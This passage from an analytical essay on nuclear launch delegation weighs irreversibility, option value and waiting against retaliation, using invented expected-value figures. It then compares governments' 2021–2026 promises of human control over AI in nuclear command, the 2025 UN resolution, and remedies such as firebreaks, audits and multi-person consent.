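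### Why irreversibility matters beyond the size of the harm

Death is permanent, so a count of deaths already includes much of what is bad about an irreversible launch. If irreversibility is a separate moral reason, it has to affect what someone should do in a way that the number of deaths does not.

A decision that cannot be undone carries extra weight when more information is on the way. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Suppose, with invented figures, that logging an old forest is worth 60, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so logging looks better. But if the owner will learn the true value next year, she can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth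 100 and log it if it is not. Ignoring the cost of a year's delay, this plan is worth 80 on average. The extra 20 is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. She loses it if she logs now, because she can't restore an ancient forest after cutting it down.

The same reasoning applies to a doubtful warning of attack. A commander can send bombers into the air and call them back if the warning proves false, so the mistake wastes little more than fuel. Launching missiles on the same warning gives up the chance to correct the mistake. Even a leader who cares only about expected results and has no particular dislike of risk therefore has a reason to wait.

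The philosopher Hans Jonas thought some stakes were too high for this kind of calculation. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he accepted that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a statesman may even risk the nation's existence to save it from something terrible. But he argued that nobody may risk the existence of humanity. Even if an individual has a right to commit suicide, he reasoned, humanity has no such right for a leader to exercise on its behalf. Rohlfing would apply a similar rule to the design of any security system.

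Taken literally, Jonas's rule condemns any arsenal that might end human life, whoever has launch authority. It gives less guidance if every choice carries some risk to humanity, as when giving up delegation might tempt an enemy into an attack that leads to a global war. The rule is easier to apply once an attack has happened. A nation that held fire might lose its independence, but it would add no more soot to the atmosphere, whereas retaliation might turn a war that humanity would survive into one that it would not. A crew could take this into account, but an automated system would retaliate anyway unless its designers had foreseen the problem.

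Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why extinction might need a rule of its own. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The last 1 per cent would be about 80 million people today, but they could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the survivors might prevent almost all of human history.

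If future people's lives count morally, even a small chance of extinction can matter a great deal. Suppose ten trillion people would live in the future and a large nuclear exchange had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. The expected loss would be ten billion future lives, more than the number of people alive now. These figures are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them. Some philosophers reply that people who never exist have not lost anything. If they are right, killing everyone is worse than killing 99 percent of people mainly because another 80 million die. But anyone unsure whether they are right has a reason to avoid extinction, since no one would be left to correct the mistake.

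It is uncertain whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that an expert commission for the medical journal *The Lancet* believes nuclear war has "extinction potential", though an accompanying editorial calls the likelihood low. Toon compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact that wiped out about 75 per cent of known species 66 million years ago, but says the asteroid's effects were more extreme. Even after the largest war in the table, more than a billion people would still have food. The danger Parfit describes is therefore a reason to avoid a large exchange, but a much weaker objection to a delegate who could fire only a few weapons.

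### What it is worth to wait

Suppose a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the leader waits, she will learn whether it is, but her chance of being able to retaliate will fall from 100 to 70 per cent. Let *V* be the value of having retaliated against a real attack, and *M* the harm of a mistaken launch.

Launching now has an expected value of 0.1*V* − 0.9*M*. Waiting has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.7*V*, or 0.07*V*, because the leader will not launch if the warning is false. Launching now is better only if 0.03*V* is greater than 0.9*M*, so retaliating must be worth more than 30 times the harm of a mistaken launch. If delegation keeps the chance of retaliation at 95 per cent, waiting is worth 0.095*V*, and retaliating must be worth more than 180 times that harm.

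If a mistaken launch would kill 200 million people, as in the earlier examples, 30 times the harm is equivalent to six billion deaths. No sensible leader could value retaliation that highly, especially since it is doubtful that retaliation has any moral value at all. She should wait whether or not she has delegated launch authority. Delegation is more likely to affect the decision when the warning is more convincing:

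| Chance that the warning is real | Launching now is better without delegation if *V* exceeds | Launching now is better with delegation if *V* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30*M* | 180*M* |
| 50 per cent | 3.3*M* | 20*M* |
| 90 per cent | 0.37*M* | 2.2*M* |

A leader who is 90 per cent confident that a warning is real, and who values retaliation as much as avoiding a mistaken launch, should launch immediately if launch authority has not been delegated, but wait if it has. Yarynich's argument that Perimeter gave leaders time is strongest here. Few warnings justify that much confidence, but a frightened leader may believe that one does.

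The most serious omission from this calculation is the chance that the delegate makes a mistake. Suppose that if the 10 per cent warning is false, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the crew or device launches anyway while the leader is waiting. Compared with waiting without delegation, delegation then gains 0.025*V* through a better chance of retaliation but loses 0.009*M* through mistaken launches. It is worthwhile only if *V* is more than 0.36*M*. If *M* is 200 million deaths, *V* must be equivalent to saving more than 72 million lives. If retaliation would save nobody and has no other value, delegation does only harm once the warning has arrived. Its benefit would have to come from deterring attacks beforehand, or from calming a leader who would otherwise have launched.

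The calculation also assumes that waiting will reveal the truth, but an accidental explosion could still look like an attack. It leaves out the benefit of an early launch destroying enemy missiles before they take off. It assigns the same value to retaliation by the delegate and by the leader, although an isolated crew may know less about whom it could still save. It covers only the minutes after a warning, but a standing delegation can go wrong on any day.

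### Whether the argument proves too much

People treat irreversibility as a reason to demand better evidence before acting. It cannot always be a decisive objection, because a soldier who fires a rifle also does something that nobody can undo, and no army could fight under such a rule. A court can release and compensate a wrongly convicted prisoner but not an executed one, so many people think the death penalty needs stronger proof or is never justified. After a mistaken shooting, an army can investigate and change its orders before the next patrol. Firing hundreds of missiles at once leaves no chance to learn from the first. Limiting a delegate to a few weapons, or requiring a pause after the first launch, would preserve some of that chance.

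Failing to respond can be irreversible too. A leader who waits may be dead within minutes, and a state that has lost its missiles cannot use them later. Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't favour inaction as such, since a person sometimes has to act to keep a valuable choice open. The calculation accounts for this by including the lost chance to retaliate. But permanence alone doesn't make the two losses equally bad. A mistaken launch kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a missed retaliation may cause no further deaths. Waiting is hardest to defend when an early response would stop further attacks on survivors, because waiting could then lead to deaths too.

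Deterrence raises a more difficult problem, because a government can't make a threat credible by committing itself to carry it out if it can easily reverse that commitment. The enemy might frighten a living leader into switching the system off, or steal the code and switch it off directly. Codes can reduce the danger of forged orders, but any channel for cancelling a launch gives the enemy something to attack.

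If a leader can revoke a delegation of launch authority only while she is alive and in contact, a decapitating strike that kills her leaves the delegation in force. Revocability therefore does little to reduce the deterrent effect that justifies delegation. It does more to weaken a threat in a dispute between living leaders, such as Putin's imaginary threat in the British experiment. This is a further advantage when the threat protects an aggressor's gains.

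### Taking the authority back

Current missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but a leader can revoke a commander's pre-delegated authority with an order, provided the order can still reach the commander. The commander may still be able to launch, because they already have the codes. To remove that ability, the state also has to change the codes or disable the equipment that uses them. Activating Perimeter created a similar problem, because a later message could order the crews to stand down but could not take back any unlock codes they had received.

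The British letters are easier to override. A prime minister cannot replace the letter on a submarine at sea, but the commander has no reason to open it while the prime minister's orders are getting through by radio. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officers can use information like this even if nobody sent it as an order. A device can respond to a cancellation signal as well as a crew can, but it won't detect a news programme from a capital presumed destroyed unless its designers planned for that.

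The designers also have to decide what should happen if no signal arrives. In the timed Soviet design, silence would have led to a launch. A safer system would let the authority expire unless the leader renewed it. If it expired at once, killing the leader would end the delegation and defeat its purpose, but a delay can solve this. Suppose she renews the authority every day during a crisis, and each renewal lasts for three days. If an attack kills her, the officers still have at least two days to decide. After that their authority ends, and a timed lock on the weapons could enforce the limit even if they disagreed. An enemy could try to block the renewals before attacking, but would have to stop the leader from getting through by any route for more than two days.

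This arrangement suits a deciding crew better than a device. The officers could use the time to look for a surviving government, but a later expiry date would not help a device that launched as soon as its conditions were met. The arrangement also requires missiles that can survive for several days, so a state that keeps its weapons in vulnerable silos would find it harder to adopt.

Some delegations last because no one ends them. Perimeter has outlasted the Soviet Union, which built it. British practice is better in this respect because officials destroy a departing prime minister's letters unopened, so each successor has to write new ones. Other delegations could also expire whenever the leader changes. The new leader would then have to find out how the system works before deciding whether to renew the delegation.

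## Rules that require human control, and what they leave open

A state could set expiry dates for its delegations of launch authority without anyone else's agreement. The rules governments have announced since 2022 are much less specific. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, mainly because artificial intelligence is spreading through their armed forces. These promises rule out delegating launch authority to some machines, but they hardly restrict delegating it to officers in a bunker.

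### What governments have promised

In January 2021 an American advisory commission on artificial intelligence recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House that year, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* proposing a similar statement, which Defense Department officials found odd because they couldn't see why anyone would do otherwise.

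Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That August, in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 has almost the same wording, but specifies that the decisions are the president's.

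Informing a decision includes detecting missiles, assessing the warning and preparing options, while executing it includes sending the order and launching the weapons. A government that promises human control only over the decision itself could still let one machine assess the attack and another carry out the order.

The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is of this narrower kind. They affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement. He described it as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write on military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) that China had publicly agreed to human control, which they called a valuable first step.

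Congress made it American policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. The section contains nothing about the information the president receives.

In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This wording omitted the earlier phrase "all actions critical to," which had required human involvement in every critical step. The change may be only editorial, but one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording.

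In its report of the same month, Russia claims that human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Russia had told the United Nations in December 2024 that it accepted human control as an important constraint on military artificial intelligence, but objected to using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

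| Statement | Human control of informing the decision | Of making it | Of executing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| American posture review, October 2022 | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, for fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
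| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Not specified; all "relevant weapons systems" to be under human control | Not specified | Not specified |
| American national report, May 2026 | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Russian national report, May 2026 | Not specified; human judgement "decisive" in general | Not specified | Not specified |
| Indian statements, February and October 2026 | No | Yes | No |
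| Pakistani reply to a United Nations resolution | No | Yes | No |

India did not broaden its position during 2026. According to News India Times (2026), its delegate told the United Nations on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that artificial intelligence in nuclear command "raises real questions". Pakistan has also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea, which repeats the Western formula about informing and executing. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable promise by Israel or North Korea.

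### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the operative text.

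Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The delegate from Mexico, which proposed the text, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the resolution created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, and four of those had already promised some form of human control.

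The American objection that observers quoted most was to a companion resolution on military artificial intelligence in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States complained the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, add that the United States called any attempt to settle the future of artificial intelligence at the United Nations a gross violation of national sovereignty. These objections may also explain the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but they can't explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution.

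Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists a joint explanation of the nuclear vote by France, Britain and the United States, and a separate one by Russia. The resolution's text suggests some possible objections. The Assembly demanded human control over entire command systems, whereas the three Western states had promised human involvement in critical actions. It also asked governments to tell other states how they were keeping their promises. Eight states voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the agenda for 2026.

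It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on a successor resolution in late 2026. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports the disarmament committee's October vote on a Japanese text, and UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) says the full Assembly was expected to adopt it in early December. Neither article mentions a new resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command.

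Negotiations on other autonomous weapons made little progress either. At a conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The countries agreed only to hold more talks within two years.

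### Testing the promises against real systems

Perimeter with a bunker crew satisfies any promise that covers only the decision to launch, because people make that decision. It might break a strict promise that people must also carry out the launch, since missiles in silos could respond to the command rockets without any action by their own crews. Russia has made no such promise. Its claim of strict oversight by the highest leaders is harder to reconcile with Perimeter, because a bunker crew would receive launch authority only when those leaders seemed to be dead or out of contact. Russia could answer that the leaders exercised that oversight by sending the preliminary command.

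The fully automatic mode works only if a leader has activated it, and a government could call that the human decision, even though the mode seems to be exactly what these promises are meant to prevent. Lowther and McGiffin defend their automatic mode in much the same way, arguing that the president has already chosen the responses. Biden and Xi's sentence does not specify whether a decision made before the attack counts.

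Section 1638 is stricter on this point because it requires human action in carrying out the president's decision, which rules out a missile that launches with nobody acting after that decision. However, it applies only to artificial intelligence, so it might not cover a device that connects ordinary seismic sensors to a launch switch, which might not need any. The General Assembly avoided this gap by demanding human control of all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence".

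A sealed letter also passes, because the prime minister makes a decision and the submarine's crew carries it out. The British promise of *political* control is stricter than the others, since it seems to require control by someone who holds political office. A letter ordering or forbidding retaliation would satisfy it, but a letter telling the commander to use his own judgement arguably would not, because no politician would then decide whether to retaliate.

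The American promises would not rule out pre-delegation. If a general launched under a standing grant of authority, the government could say that the launch was not the president's decision, so a promise about executing the president's decisions did not apply. Or it could say that the grant was the president's decision and that human beings executed it.

The promises omit delegation to small crews because the governments were addressing artificial intelligence, not every danger in nuclear command. But the omission matters when a government cites its promise as evidence that its launch system is under control. The promises might even encourage hidden delegation. A state that fears a decapitating strike will still fear one after giving up automated retaliation, and the obvious alternative is to give launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

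### Whether quick approval is control

During its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more artificial intelligence in its response.

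Suppose a program recommends nuclear retaliation and an officer has 30 seconds to approve it by pressing a button. There is a human in the loop, but he barely has time to read the recommendation. He would control the launch only in that he could refuse to press the button.

Real control also requires some way to tell when the machine is wrong. The officer needs information that did not come from the program, enough time to use it, and an option other than the one the program recommends. Control also depends on what happens if he does nothing. His confusion is relatively safe if no launch follows, but if the program launches unless he objects, hesitating has the same effect as approving.

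Two arrangements can satisfy the same promise of human control but carry very different risks, depending on these conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program mistakenly recommends a launch once in 1,000 years. An officer with half an hour and a separate line to the radar stations might catch nine in ten of its mistakes, leaving a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a mistaken launch, the maximum in the main break-even example for delegation. An officer with two minutes and only the program's own display might catch one in ten, leaving a yearly risk of 9 in 10,000.

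Presidents already choose from a prepared list of options within minutes. If approving a machine's recommendation isn't control, a president who follows a general's advice may not have control either. This objection is partly right and a good reason to worry about the ordinary procedure. Still, a president can ask what the general's advice is based on, and other advisers may disagree with it. A president can question a program too, but its answers may repeat the mistake that produced the recommendation, and automation bias makes people less likely to ask.

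Artificial intelligence could give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner. Su and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and McGuire expects the technology to be "hugely beneficial" for early warning. He says people misunderstand the American policy when they think it excludes artificial intelligence from nuclear command altogether. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat quoted in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), fears that faster processing will instead shorten human deliberation. The effect depends on whether leaders use the minutes saved to check the warning or to respond sooner.

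It is also unclear how far the Pentagon has brought artificial intelligence into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp think these operations are a low priority in its adoption of the technology. Yet Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that the technology was "now integral" to its mission. The commander was describing its use to analyze large amounts of data, not to decide whether to launch, so both accounts could be true. But that analysis may inform a launch decision, and a promise of human control over only the decision would not cover the analysis.

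### Comparing the remedies

The table compares seven ways to improve on the current promises. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested most of these measures in a nuclear crisis.

| Remedy | Error | Accountability | Consent | Irreversibility | Cost in deterrence | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Helps a little | Helps | Helps a little | No effect | None | The wording, but not compliance |
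| Technical barriers | Helps against machine error | Helps a little | No effect | Helps prevent automatic launches | Small if a crew can still retaliate | Inspectors with access could |
| Audits | Helps | Helps most | Helps if the findings are public | Only by finding faults beforehand | Small if details stay secret | National auditors could; rivals probably could not |
| The Rome appeal | Only if governments act on it | Little effect | Encourages public debate | Only if governments act on it | None | It contains no commitment by states to verify |
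| Giving up launch on warning | Helps most | Helps a little, by allowing time for questions | No direct effect | Helps most | Possibly large for a state that relies on silos | Partly |
| Published succession rules | Helps a little | Helps | Helps most | No effect | Small if locations stay secret | The rules, but not the absence of secret grants |
| More than one person's consent | Helps if their judgements are independent | Mixed | Helps if one of them holds elected office | Helps by allowing an objection before launch | Depends on how many people must survive | National auditors could |

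Su and colleagues find that some states may take human control to mean a human in the loop, others a human on the loop, and others something else. States also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China it refers mainly to software and applications for command, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore promise human control of nuclear command, control and communications but mean different systems.

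A useful definition of human control would specify who must decide, what they must be able to check, and whether a decision made before the attack counts. It could cover duty crews as easily as machines. Russia's complaint that such terms are undefined is a reason to define them, although Russia used it to argue for keeping them out of agreements. Definitions would make a broken promise easier to recognise but would not stop a state from breaking one secretly.

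**Technical barriers.** Kimball recommends "firebreaks" that would block the use of nuclear weapons without human approval. He would keep programs that assist early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and would not let software select nuclear targets. A physical gap is better than code that forbids a launch, because an attacker or a programming error could make the code fail. Kimball also worries about connections between nuclear and conventional command systems, since an attack on a conventional network might look like an attack on the nuclear one. Separating the networks would reduce that danger.

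A barrier does not protect against a crew that misreads the situation. It can also block a valid order, which is the always/never dilemma again. It weakens deterrence only slightly if a crew can still retaliate. Verification is harder, because an inspector could see that no cable joined two machines but would have to trust that nobody connected them after the inspection. Vaddi points out that states keep the integration of artificial intelligence into their armed forces secret, and few would let a rival inspect it.

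Kimball (2026) proposes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that military officials report regularly on the artificial intelligence they use in nuclear operations, and that there also be independent audits. In his earlier speech, he suggested that governments report to a standing international group of experts. National auditors could see secret designs, while an international group would probably see much less but could still compare governments' claims.

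These audits would cover only software, so they would miss a crew that used no software. Extending them to every delegation of launch authority would be simple in principle. Auditors could ask how many people hold the authority, under what conditions, and when someone last reviewed the arrangement, but a government that wanted to hide a delegation could still withhold the records.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. Kimball reports that they urged governments to act now, with help from the companies that develop the technology, to avoid recklessly integrating artificial intelligence into nuclear operations. The appeal is not binding and does not weaken deterrence. Its most likely benefit is to make governments explain their policies to people who were unaware of the issue.

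**Giving up launch on warning** would give people more real control than any definition of it could, because they could wait for evidence that a false alarm cannot produce. Kimball recommends moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, but Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding to them more firmly. They quote a retired Chinese colonel, Yang Chengjun, who claims that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

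India shows how hard the policy is to verify. Since 1998 it has promoted a United Nations resolution warning about weapons on hair-trigger alert. Yet some analysts argue that it is building the ability to launch on warning, partly by storing missiles in canisters with their warheads already fitted. Removing warheads from missiles would be a more convincing sign of restraint than a published doctrine. Inspectors could confirm the removal on land, but checking a submarine on patrol would reveal its location.

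Riding out an attack before responding would reduce the danger from false alarms, but it also makes delegation more attractive, because the leader is more likely to die before ordering a response. That might increase the danger from an isolated crew. A state with submarines that can survive for weeks could reduce both dangers by allowing time to re-establish a government.

**Published succession rules**, set by law, could list in order the offices whose holders may order a launch, and make any launch on other authority unlawful. They are the only remedy in the table aimed directly at hidden crews. Voters could object to the list, and officers would know whose orders to accept. The government could still keep the holders' locations secret, and in some cases their names.

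A government can publish one rule and secretly follow another, as the American election of 1964 shows. But a secret grant of launch authority would then be illegal, and an officer who received it would have a clear reason to refuse or report it. A published list might also make the named officials targets, so it should be long enough, and the officials far enough apart, that killing them all would be difficult.

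**More than one person's consent.** A rule that two people must agree before any launch order goes out would put a check above the crew, where Hering wanted one. The usual objection is that an attack may kill one of them. Much depends on how many others could take that person's place. Suppose, with invented figures, that each official has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to launch during a false alarm. Suppose also that these chances are independent:

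| Who must agree | Chance that enough officials survive to order retaliation | Chance of a mistaken order in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Both of two named officials | 64 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Any two of three | 90 per cent | 3 per cent |

Requiring any two of three officials to approve a launch guards better than relying on one official, both against a mistaken launch and against being unable to retaliate because an official has been killed. Russia seems to follow this principle with its three nuclear briefcases, at least two of which must supply a code. The advantage shrinks if one bomb could kill all three officials or one faulty display could mislead them all.

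When two officials must both consent to a launch, it can be unclear who is responsible unless a record survives of what each knew and agreed to. The state could enforce the rule by dividing the unlock codes between them, and auditors could test whether one person's codes were enough to launch. For a delegated launch, the codes held in the bunkers would have to be divided too. Otherwise a single crew could decide to launch once the government was gone, although the same decision would have required two politicians while it still existed.
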